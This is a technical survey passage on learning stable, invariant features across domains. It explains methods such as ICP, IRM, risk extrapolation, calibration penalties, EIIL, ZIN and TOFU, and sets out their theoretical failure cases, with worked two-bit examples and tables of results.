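The method selects one set by minimizing the prediction error plus penalties for the score and the number of variables. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each measured variable has a switch that is 1 if the set includes it and 0 if not. The solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the objective. If the bound for a whole group of sets is no better than the best set found so far, the solver can discard the group without examining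 its members. It can also stop early and report how far its current answer could be from the optimum.

They timed the exact solver on problems with 10 to 50 variables and three domains, with a limit of three minutes per problem. The running time rose steeply with the number of variables, and they acknowledge that solving larger problems to optimality is still difficult. A faster approximate search, which adds or removes one variable at a time, produced nearly identical estimates. They ran it on up to 100 variables and ten domains, where it recovered the direct causes more accurately than seven other methods. Part of this advantage on larger problems arose because ICP was limited to ten preselected variables and EILLS to 15 to keep running times manageable, so neither could find all of the causes when there were more causes than its limit.

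The same program can also find the variables that belong to every stable set, as ICP aims to do. For each variable, it finds the lowest score among the sets that exclude that variable. If this score is too high to be due to chance, every stable set must contain the variable. This takes one search per variable instead of one test per set. In simulations with ten variables, this procedure and ICP both kept false discoveries below the 5% target, but this procedure found more of the true causes than ICP did.

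Zhang and colleagues also used the light tunnel, where Kühne and colleagues tested stable blankets. The label was the infrared reading at the third position, and five of the 11 measured variables directly caused it: the three color settings and the angles of two polarizers. The tests used data from up to ten domains. Once there were enough domains, the approximate search best balanced finding causes against avoiding false discoveries, and it made substantially fewer false discoveries than EILLS. It did well even though its linear model was wrong, since the polarizer angles have nonlinear effects. However, the results come from one device with a known causal structure and only 11 variables.

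### The tests themselves can be wrong

A faster search is useful only if the test of each set is accurate. ICP's guarantee assumes that the test rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, which is hard to achieve with flexible models. Kook and colleagues cite a theorem by Shah and Peters showing that, when any variable in the set is continuous, no test can both limit false rejections and have a useful chance of detecting instability without further assumptions.

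Patel measured false positives (Type I errors) by applying several tests to the true direct causes in simulated data. This set is stable by construction, so every rejection is a false positive. The simulations had ten variables and five domains, and the tests had a nominal error rate of 0.05. The label depended on its causes linearly, through a curve that keeps rising, or through a curve that levels off ("saturating").

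| Test design | Type I error, linear | Type I error, rising curve | Type I error, saturating | Power to reject causes plus an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group by predicted label | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible model, group by features | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

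One test predicts the label from the features, groups cases with similar predictions and compares the residuals across domains within each group. It wrongly rejected the true causes in 49.3% of the linear simulations. Two cases can have the same predicted label but very different features, so the features within a group can still differ across domains, and the test can then reject even when P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

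The generalised covariance measure predicts both the label and the domain from the features and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, an idea that Kook and colleagues' test also uses. In the linear simulations, the measure rejected the true causes every time. Patel's explanation is that the features almost determine the domain when interventions are large, which makes the model that predicts the domain unreliable. This is probably only part of the explanation, because reducing regularization lowered the error rate from 1.000 to 0.133. The result does not necessarily apply to other versions of the test, since Kook and colleagues prove that theirs has the correct error rate in large samples under assumptions about how the domain relates to the features.

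Patel's preferred design uses a more flexible model of the label and groups cases by their features. It then shuffles the domain labels within each group to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Its error rates are much closer to the nominal 0.05. With 150 simulations each, 0.067 and 0.060 could differ from 0.05 by chance, but 0.087 is about two standard errors above it.

The larger remaining problem is the test's low power. It rejected a set containing the direct causes and one unstable effect of the label only 28% of the time. Patel argues that this does little harm if the procedure starts with small sets and reports the smallest one that passes, since it reaches the direct causes first. But a developer who wants the most accurate stable classifier would look for the most predictive set that passes, and could easily choose one that includes the unstable effect. Leaving out the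 grouping raises the power to 86%, but also raises the Type I error to 0.160 in the saturating case. The developer usually does not know the shape of the relationship, so cannot tell which test is better calibrated for the data.

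## How are stable features learned from images and other raw inputs?

ICP and the methods derived from it search through sets of measured variables. This search fails on images, where the measured variables are pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and therefore about 10²³⁶ subsets, too many to search. More fundamentally, no subset of the pixels is the stable feature. In Colored MNIST, every pixel on a pen stroke has the stroke's color, so any subset that reveals the digit's shape also reveals its color. A function of the pixels can separate shape from color. For example, adding each pixel's red and green values gives a gray image that keeps the shape but loses the color. Text has a similar problem, because whether "good" is praise depends on the words around it.

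A learner therefore has to find a representation Φ(X), usually the output of a neural network, whose relationship with the label is stable. Someone who already knows that color is the problem can easily choose a Φ that adds up the color values. Without that knowledge, the learner has to use the differences between the training domains to determine what Φ should leave out.

### Invariant risk minimization

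Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that predicts the label from Φ(X). It looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower risk than w

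Here w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w, and Rᵉ is the risk in domain e. The constraint rules out unstable representations, and the sum favors the most predictive of those that remain.

Under squared loss, the best prediction for inputs with Φ(X) = h is the mean label, E[Y|Φ(X) = h]. Under logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes, it is the log-odds of the label, which the mean determines. So one classifier can be optimal in two domains only if E[Y|Φ(X) = h] is the same in both for every value h they share. With two classes, the mean also determines P(Y|Φ(X) = h), so the constraint amounts to requiring that Φ be stable.

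In the two-bit example, if Φ is color, the mean label when color is 1 is 0.8 in the first training domain and 0.6 in the second, so no single prediction is best in both. If Φ is shape, the mean label when shape is 1 is 0.5 in both domains. Shape and a constant Φ both meet the constraint, but shape gives a lower loss, so shape is the IRM solution.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM objective is hard to optimize because it contains other optimization problems. Each time Φ changes during training, checking the constraint requires finding the best classifier in every domain again. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, which they call IRMv1, that takes little computation.

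The most obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier for each domain, can move training away from the right answer. Suppose Φ contains a stable feature and an unstable one multiplied by a small number c. The best classifier in each domain compensates by giving the unstable feature a coefficient proportional to 1/c. The distance therefore grows as c shrinks toward zero, then drops to zero when c is exactly zero and the unstable feature is gone. Training that changes c in small steps would move it away from zero instead of removing the unstable feature.

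Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far w is from satisfying the condition for a minimum, which is that the gradient of the risk is zero. This creates another loophole, because the network could make the gradient as small as it likes by shrinking Φ and enlarging w, without changing a single prediction. They close it by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ produce the prediction itself. The result is

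minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ]

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope measures what would happen if we multiplied all of the network's outputs by a number slightly above 1. If the risk in some domain would fall, the predictions are too timid for that domain, and if it would rise, they are too bold. A predictor that is optimal in a domain has a slope of zero there.

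In the two-bit example, with labels of 1 and −1 and a loss of half the squared error, the slope for a predictor f is E[f²] − E[fY]. The best color-only predictor on the pooled data is 0.7 times the color. Its slope is 0.49 − 0.56 = −0.07 in the first domain and 0.49 − 0.42 = 0.07 in the second, because color predicts the label better in the first domain.

| Predictor | Slope, domain 1 | Slope, domain 2 | Sum of squared slopes | Total training loss | Test loss |
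|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, which uses shape and color | −0.042 | 0.042 | 0.0036 | 0.436 | 0.985 |
| Color only | −0.070 | 0.070 | 0.0098 | 0.510 | 1.305 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The ERM predictor has the lowest training loss, and its penalty is small because the two training domains are similar. The weight λ has to exceed about 87 before the shape-only predictor has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty. IRMv1 stays close to ERM when the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty makes it give up a good deal of training accuracy to remove a small discrepancy between the domains. Kamath and colleagues confirm that requiring the slopes to be exactly zero leads to the shape-only predictor here, although they also found a similar two-bit problem in which it does not.

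### What IRM achieved in the original tests

On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRMv1 with ERM and with a network that was given only grayscale images and so could not use color.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost, without anyone specifying that color was the unstable feature. It did not remove color's influence entirely. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of the label against the network's output, the curves for the domains still diverged at extreme outputs, where there were few training examples.

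The dataset suits the method in some ways, since its classes are balanced and its digits have the same distribution in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a method enforcing class-conditional invariance, meaning invariance of P(Φ|Y), could in principle do equally well. The result is therefore evidence that a network can learn to ignore an unstable feature, but not that enforcing stability works better than enforcing class-conditional invariance.

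Invariant Risk Minimization also tested linear models on a larger version of its three-variable example, with ten causes of the label and ten effects. Half of the eight setups mixed all 20 variables, so each measured input combined causes and effects, and no subset of the inputs was stable. IRMv1 estimated the true coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight setups. ICP was conservative, as usual, and rejected most of the causes.

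For such linear mixtures, a representation that is stable across enough sufficiently varied training domains is guaranteed to be stable in all the domains the model allows. If Φ keeps r dimensions of a d-dimensional input, the number required is roughly d − r + d/r. With 1,000 input dimensions and r = 10, that is about 1,090 domains. Two were enough for Colored MNIST, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect many problems are similarly easy, but they could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear representations.

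### Making the losses equal

A simpler penalty compares only the losses. Color agrees with the label more often in the first training domain than in the second, so a predictor that relies on color has a lower loss in the first. In the two-bit example, the ERM predictor's losses are 0.167 and 0.269, while the shape-only predictor's loss is 0.375 in both. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose adding the variance of the training risks to the objective:

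minimize Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

This is V-REx, the simpler of the two versions of risk extrapolation. A large β can make the network do worse on the domain where it was doing best, as happens with the shape-only predictor here.

The name comes from an argument about which new domains to prepare for. An older method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss in the worst training domain. This protects against any mixture of the training domains, since the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate losses. But color agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in every mixture of the two training domains, so group DRO still has reason to use it. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. If we give the first domain a weight of −7 and the second a weight of 8, the agreement is

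8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%

which is exactly the test domain. The same weights give the test loss of any predictor. For ERM, 8 × 0.269 − 7 × 0.167 is 0.985 before rounding, the loss that Kamath and colleagues calculated directly. If a predictor's two training losses are equal, its loss is the same at every point along this line, however far the test domain lies from the training domains. The second version of the method, MM-REx, minimizes the worst loss over all weights above a chosen negative limit.

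Equal losses are not the same as stability. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses identify the causes of the label in a linear model if, among other conditions, the domains include three interventions on every input, each fixing it at a different value. Three values are enough because any predictor other than the causal one has equal losses only if all three solve the same quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. Their more general theorem assumes that the label is equally predictable whatever the values of the inputs. If it isn't, as in the earlier example of patients with and without a rash, a stable feature can have unequal losses, and the penalty counts against it.

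Comparing losses can also help under pure covariate shift. The whole input is then stable, so IRM has nothing to remove, but risk extrapolation still pushes a network to improve on the kinds of input it handles badly. This is useful if the network is too small or has seen too few examples of those inputs. However, a domain's loss can be high either because the network has learned it poorly or because its labels are noisy, and the losses alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

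On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and MM-REx 66.1%, about the same as IRMv1, while group DRO reached 22.3%. Krueger and colleagues used the same training settings as Arjovsky and colleagues, and note that such results depend on tuning with data from the test domain, which a developer would not have.

They then made the problem harder by also varying how common certain classes, digits or shades were in each training domain. V-REx beat IRMv1 in all three variants. To check whether poor settings explained IRMv1's weaker results, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the stronger levels, IRMv1 never did better than guessing. V-REx did, but in only 4.4% of the trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades.

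### Calibration in every domain

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of disease are ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, consider a classifier for which the disease rate among such patients is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another. The features that lead it to output 90% are associated with different disease rates at the two hospitals, which suggests that it relies on an unstable feature.

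Calibration is connected to stability because the classifier's output f(X) can be treated as a feature. If f is calibrated in every training domain, then P(Y = 1|f(X) = 0.9) is 0.9 in all of them, and likewise for every other output, so f(X) is a stable feature. Conversely, if f(X) is stable but its probabilities are wrong, they are wrong in the same way in every domain, so a single correction can calibrate f in all of them. Wald and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the mean squared error.

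In the two-bit example, the ERM predictor gives a 94.4% chance that Y = 1 when shape and color are both 1. This is correct for the pooled data but not for either training domain, where the true figures are 96.4% and 92.3%. Checking calibration only on pooled data would therefore miss these errors. A predictor based on shape outputs 75% or 25%, and these probabilities are correct in every domain. Calibration cannot replace accuracy as a goal, since a classifier that always outputs 50% is also perfectly calibrated in this example.

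Wald and colleagues suggest three ways to use this. The first is to choose, among models that are accurate enough in training, the one with the lowest average calibration error across the training domains. The second leaves the network alone and adjusts its outputs with an increasing function, fitted to minimize the error in the worst domain. The third adds a penalty during training, called CLOvE, which is the sum over domains of

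(1/m²) Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

Here m is the number of examples in the domain, pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to its own prediction for example i, and cᵢ is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if not. The kernel k gives more weight to pairs with similar probabilities. If the network is too confident about a group of similar predictions, the differences cᵢ − pᵢ are mostly negative, their products are mostly positive, and the penalty is high. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero exactly when the network is calibrated in every training domain. In the two-bit problem where IRMv1 fails, only the shape-based predictor and the constant predictor have a CLOvE penalty of zero.

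In one experiment, 300 models were trained on Colored MNIST using ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE with many different settings, and each was evaluated on held-out data from the training domains. Average calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test domain, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Calibration error could therefore help researchers choose settings without test data, which was a weak point of the earlier experiments. However, the correlation comes from a single dataset, in which the unstable feature's relationship to the label differs between the training domains.

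Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier calibrated in every training domain gives no weight to the unstable features if the data are normally distributed within each class and there are more than twice as many domains as unstable features. Like the guarantees for IRM and risk extrapolation, this one is for linear models and requires more domains as the number of features grows. Wald and colleagues describe their theorems as motivation for the method and not as a full justification.

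### Using a classifier's mistakes in another domain

IRM, risk extrapolation and CLOvE train a single network with an added penalty. *Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) instead looks for the unstable feature first, then trains a classifier that does not depend on it. A classifier trained in one domain may rely on a feature whose link to the label is weaker in another. If so, its mistakes in the second domain will mostly be on examples where that feature is misleading.

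The algorithm has three stages:

1. Train a separate classifier in each domain.
2. Use each classifier to divide every other domain into the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train the final classifier to minimize the loss on the worst of these groups.

In the two-bit example, the classifier from the first domain follows color whenever color and shape conflict. In the second domain, it is right on 80% of examples. Color agrees with the label in all of those examples and in none of the rest, while shape agrees with the label in 75% of each group. The third stage therefore favors shape, because a final classifier that followed color would be wrong on every example the first classifier got wrong.

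The last stage is group DRO, which fails when its groups are the original domains because color helps predict the label in both. Dividing the examples by whether the classifier labels them correctly creates groups in which color correlates with the label in opposite directions. The worst-group loss is an upper bound on the loss in an equal mixture of these two groups, where color and label are uncorrelated. The "interpolation" in the method's name refers to such mixtures. Bao and colleagues report accuracy 23.85 percentage points higher than IRM's on artificial domains, and worst-group accuracy 12.41 points higher on natural ones.

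The proof assumes the first classifier picks each label at random, with the probability it estimates, but the algorithm uses a classifier that always predicts the more likely label. This difference matters when the stable feature is more predictive than the unstable one. Suppose shape, the stable feature, agrees with the label 90% of the time in both domains, while color agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both classifiers follow shape, so their mistakes are exactly the examples where shape is misleading. Minimizing the worst-group loss would then favor color. The method is therefore safest when ordinary training most clearly relies on the unstable feature.

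### Are domain labels needed?

Every method so far needs to know which domain each example came from, but this information is often missing. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot divide a pooled dataset into domains by itself.

Their counterexample is a pooled dataset in which shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and color 85% of the time, independently within each class. Two equal-sized domains could have produced it in either of these ways:

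| | Shape agrees with label | Color agrees with label | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% | Shape |
| Second possibility | 70% and 80% | 85% and 85% | Color |

The pooled data are identical in the two cases, so an algorithm given only inputs and labels must return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one. More data would not help. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to a broad class of problems. Bao and colleagues add that methods which learn to ignore color when recognizing digits would also ignore it if the task were to name the color.

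*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, the best-known attempt to learn invariant features without domain labels. EIIL first trains an ordinary ERM classifier. It then searches for the division of the data that makes this classifier violate the IRM constraint as much as possible, and applies an invariant learning method to the inferred domains. On Colored MNIST, the ERM classifier relies on color, so the division separates the examples where color agrees with the label from those where it does not. This makes color look extremely unstable, so the invariant learning method discards it.

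This works only if the first classifier relies on the unstable feature. Lin and colleagues tested this with MCOLOR, a version of Colored MNIST that follows the second possibility in the table. In MCOLOR, color is stable, and shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test domain.

| Method | Has domain labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
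| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discarded color both times, which worked on Colored MNIST but failed badly on MCOLOR. IRM, which was given the true domains, did well on both. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) replaces the two stages with alternating updates, so the invariant model can be used to improve the inferred domains during training. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that this approach still needs an assumption about which features are unstable.

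### Inferring domains from other information

What can make the problem solvable is a further variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, learns a function that assigns examples to domains using only Z. For each inferred domain, it also trains a separate classifier on the shared representation Φ. If the separate classifier does better than the shared one, the relationship between Φ and the label differs in that domain. The method minimizes

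(pooled risk) + λ Σₖ [ (risk of the shared classifier in domain k) − (risk of domain k's own classifier) ]

over Φ and the shared classifier, while choosing the division into domains that makes the penalty as large as possible.

ZIN provably finds the stable features if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions. First, dividing the data by Z must never make a stable feature look unstable. Second, for every unstable feature, some division by Z must reveal that it is unstable. If either condition fails, ZIN can discard a stable feature or keep an unstable one.

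The first condition restricts the choice of Z. If Z identified each example, the algorithm could put all the examples where shape agrees with the label into one domain and the rest into another, and shape would appear completely unstable. EIIL has this freedom because it assigns each example separately. Z also cannot be a direct cause or an effect of the label, because it would then carry information about the label that the stable features lack. Dividing the data at random does not work either, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, because random subsets all have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which features are unstable.

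Lin and colleagues simulated a stable feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and an unstable one whose agreement fell from 99.9% to 70% halfway through the training period. ZIN, which was given the time of each example but not its domain, was 85.4% accurate in the worst of four test domains. IRM, which was given the true domains, was 85.5% accurate, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

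Results on photographs depended on the choice of Z. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling, using training data in which smiling was correlated with gender. When Z was one other attribute of the face, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, including youth and eyeglasses. IRM reached 75.0% using domains based on gender itself. The extra attributes presumably helped because some of them are related to gender, so a developer needs some idea of what is likely to vary.

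In a test on satellite data, ZIN identified land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Its accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate directly helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without any Z, so its assumption can hold in real data, but no one could have confirmed this in advance from the pooled training data.

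### Transferring unstable features from a related task

A developer can also learn which features are unstable from a different task that shares them. For example, they might have pictures of cows and camels from several countries, but pictures of sheep and antelopes from only one. The background is likely to be misleading in both tasks. Bao and colleagues' method, TOFU ("transfer of unstable features"), learns from the first task which features to ignore in the second.

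Training a stable classifier on the first task (the source) and reusing its representation for the second (the target) can fail badly. In one test, a network trained to recognize odd digits regardless of color was 70.9% accurate on its own task, but a classifier for even digits built on its representation was 14.4% accurate when the colors changed. The odd-digit network ignored color in its final predictions, but its representation still encoded color, and the even-digit classifier used that information.

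TOFU transfers the unstable feature instead. Like Predict then Interpolate, it begins by training a classifier in each source domain and splitting the examples in the other domains by whether the classifier predicts them correctly. Under the assumptions of the earlier proof and some further ones, Bao and colleagues show that, among examples with the same label, two that a classifier gets right have more similar unstable features than one it gets right and one it gets wrong. Comparing only examples with the same label keeps differences between the classes from being confused with differences in the unstable feature.

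The next step trains a new representation, f_Z, to reflect this similarity. It takes two batches of correct predictions, A and B, and one batch of incorrect predictions, C, all with the same label, and minimizes

max( 0, δ + ‖f_Z(A) − f_Z(B)‖² − ‖f_Z(A) − f_Z(C)‖² )

where f_Z(A) is the average over the batch and δ is a margin. The loss is zero once A is closer to B than to C by at least the margin. In the animal example, cows on grass would end up near other cows on grass and far from cows on sand.

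TOFU then applies f_Z to the target task. Within each class, it clusters examples with similar values of f_Z, so that sheep on grass and sheep on sand fall into different clusters. It then trains the target classifier to minimize the loss in the worst cluster. The target task needs no domain labels because TOFU has already used the source task's domains to identify the unstable feature.

Bao and colleagues tested 12 pairs of source and target tasks from four datasets. TOFU's average accuracy was 79.3%, 22.9 percentage points above the best competing method and 0.3 points below an "oracle" that was given the unstable feature. Results differed greatly between the datasets.

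| Dataset | Unstable feature | TOFU's gain over the best competitor for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Artificial color | 48 to 55 points |
| Beer reviews | Artificial word added to the text | 16 to 24 points |
| Abstracts on cancer genes | Mention of breast cancer | 4 to 6 points |
| Photographs of birds | Land or water background | 4 to 5 points |

The gains are largest on the datasets where the researchers inserted the unstable feature and made it misleading in the test domain. On the other two datasets, the feature was only uninformative at test time, so there was less accuracy to recover. TOFU was still close to the oracle on both.

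Another test used celebrity photographs, with age as the domain. The source task was detecting eyeglasses and the target task was detecting blond hair, for which the training data contained only the older group. Bao and colleagues divided the test photographs by each of 38 other attributes and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. TOFU averaged 84.9%, compared with 66.8% for the best competitor and 57.6% for EIIL. Although neither method had access to gender, the share of men differed by 14 percentage points between TOFU's clusters but by only 2 between EIIL's inferred domains.

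TOFU does not help if the two tasks have no unstable features in common, or if the shared features are equally reliable in every source domain.

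## When do these training methods keep unstable features?

IRM, risk extrapolation and CLOvE each rely on a condition that predictors based on stable features should meet and other predictors should not. Training can therefore keep an unstable feature if a predictor that uses it also meets the condition, or if the predictor based on stable features fails it. Both can happen even with two features and unlimited data.

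### A two-bit problem that IRMv1 gets wrong

Kamath and colleagues change the numbers in the two-bit example so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Color agrees 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Shape is now the stronger signal as well as the stable one, which should make the problem easier. They solve exactly for ERM, for the full IRM objective and for "linear IRM", in which the classifier on top of Φ can only multiply Φ by a number. IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as its penalty weight λ grows.

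| Predictor | Output when shape = 1, color = 1 | Output when shape = 1, color = −1 | Loss, training domain 1 | Loss, training domain 2 | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

All three predictors follow shape when the features conflict, so each is right 90% of the time in every domain. They differ in how much color changes their confidence. Linear IRM gives color a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for ERM, so its loss is higher when color reverses. As λ increases, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from ERM's to linear IRM's, so a stronger penalty raises the loss when color reverses.

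Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short explanation. Write the predictor as w₁ · shape + w₂ · color, and let a and b be the correlations of shape and color with the label. The slope that IRMv1 penalizes is then

w₁² + w₂² − w₁a + w₂b(2w₁a − 1)

Only b differs between domains. Setting w₂ to zero removes b from the slope, and the predictor then ignores color. Setting w₁ to 1/(2a) also removes b, because the bracket becomes zero. When color is more reliable, the predictor matches the label better, which favors larger outputs. But color also agrees with shape more often, which already makes the outputs larger, and the two effects cancel at this value of w₁. A suitable w₂ then makes the remaining terms zero, so the slope is zero in every domain even though the predictor uses color.

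This second solution exists only if a² is greater than ½, meaning shape agrees with the label more than 85.4% of the time (or less than 14.6%). In the original example they agree 75% of the time, so IRMv1 has no such solution. Extra training domains don't help if color agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time in all of them, because the slope is still zero in each and the training loss is still lower than with shape alone.

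Full IRM rejects this predictor because it compares the training domains' mean labels separately at each output. When the output is 0.29, the mean label is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second. Linear IRM accepts the predictor because it only checks whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would lower the loss, and errors at one output offset errors at another. The calibration penalty CLOvE avoids this failure because it checks the individual probabilities.

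Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these frequencies. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, so it lost the advantage it had on the original dataset. The exact solution would be worse than ERM. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the color separately from the gray image.

Sampling error causes a different problem, because it can make IRM discard shape along with color. Kamath and colleagues added a third training domain to the original frequencies and moved each frequency by at most half a percentage point. Linear IRM finds the shape-only predictor with the exact frequencies, but it always outputs zero with the altered ones because no useful predictor has a slope of exactly zero in all three domains. IRMv1 is less fragile because a moderate λ allows small differences, but above some value of λ its output also drops abruptly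 to zero. λ must be large enough to remove color and small enough to keep shape, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it. They suggest relaxing the full IRM constraint so that the shared classifier only has to be nearly optimal in each domain, but they leave open how to do this in practice.

### Fewer domains than unstable features

With only one unstable feature, two domains can be enough to expose it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider what happens when there are many. In their model, the label Y is 1 or −1, with the same class frequencies everywhere, and the features are normally distributed within each class:

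stable features ~ N(Y·μ, σ²I)

unstable features in domain e ~ N(Y·μₑ, σₑ²I)

Here μ and σ are the same in every domain, while μₑ and σₑ can change. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain and could in principle recover all the features from the input X.

If X is a linear function of the features, the solution to the IRM objective is the best stable predictor if and only if there are more training domains than unstable features. Otherwise, if the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some weighted combination of the unstable features has the same relationship with the label in every training domain.

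Suppose the only stable feature has mean Y, and there are two unstable features, the greenness and the brightness of the background. Their means are 2Y and Y in the first training domain, and Y and 2Y in the second. All three features have independent noise with variance 1. The sum of greenness and brightness has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both domains, so IRM does not reject it. The sum predicts the label better than the stable feature does, with an error rate of 1.7% instead of 16%. By symmetry, ERM gives greenness and brightness equal weight, so IRM and ERM produce the same linear classifier. If the means of greenness and brightness changed sign in a new domain, a classifier using only their sum would be wrong 98% of the time.

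A third training domain in which both means are Y would expose the problem, because the sum would have mean 2Y there. No other nonzero weighted combination of greenness and brightness has the same mean in all three domains. Each domain adds one condition on the weights, and with enough domains only zero weights meet them all.

More flexible classifiers would not help in the two-domain case, because the sum is fully stable across the training domains. Linear IRM failed on the two-bit problem for a different reason, which was that its check was too weak. In the two-domain case, the sum's distribution within each class is also the same in both domains, and so is the loss of any predictor based on it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to risk extrapolation and several related methods.

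They expect images to have far more unstable features than there are training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that two domains were enough in their experiments because only the stable representation could give the same mean label in both. Colored MNIST fits both accounts because color is its only unstable feature.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give a more recent example of two domains being enough. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. They tested three ways a shortcut can arise on each of three text datasets. One version inserted a word that agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one training domain, 90% in the other and 0% in the test domain. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed test data in all nine settings, by 7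 to 58 percentage points, but did 2 to 12 points worse on data like the training data. This does not contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold, because each test reversed a single designated shortcut and the threshold depends on how many directions vary between domains, not how many numbers describe the input.

Another response is to find the unstable directions without the IRM objective. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduces ISR-Mean, which calculates the average input for one class in each training domain. Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, these averages differ only because of the unstable features, so ISR-Mean finds the directions in which they differ, removes them from the input, and trains an ERM classifier on what is left.

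ISR-Mean provably finds the best stable predictor when there are more training domains than unstable features, the same threshold as for IRM. In the background example with two domains, the averages differ only in greenness minus brightness, so ISR-Mean would remove that difference and keep the misleading sum. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) calls the number of domains a method needs its "environment complexity". Avoiding a difficult optimization problem does not by itself reduce that number.

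### Predictors that change away from the training data

The threshold applies to linear problems. For nonlinear ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can look almost perfectly stable in training and still behave like ERM in a new domain. They draw a ball around the center of each class's unstable features in each training domain. Inside these balls, the predictor uses only the stable features, but outside them it uses the unstable features too, exactly as ERM would.

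With many unstable features, nearly all of the training data lie inside the balls. If there are d unstable features with variance 1 and each ball has radius √(εd), with ε between 1 and 2, the share of training data outside is at most

exp( −d(ε − 1)²/8 )

For d = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this fraction is about 3 in 10¹⁴. The predictor therefore matches the best stable one on almost every training example, and its IRM penalty is tiny. On the few remaining examples, it achieves the same lower loss as ERM, so its overall objective value can be slightly better than the stable predictor's. The number of examples needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with d.

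If a test domain's centers are far enough from all the training centers, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor is equivalent to ERM. The required distance grows only as √d, roughly the typical distance between an example and its own center. If the unstable features' relationship with the label also reverses strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, because ERM already does well in domains close to the training ones.

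The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn one rule for inputs that resemble the training data and another for inputs that don't. The same kind of construction can make any objective fail if it depends only on losses or gradients at the training inputs, since those inputs hardly constrain what a flexible network does elsewhere.

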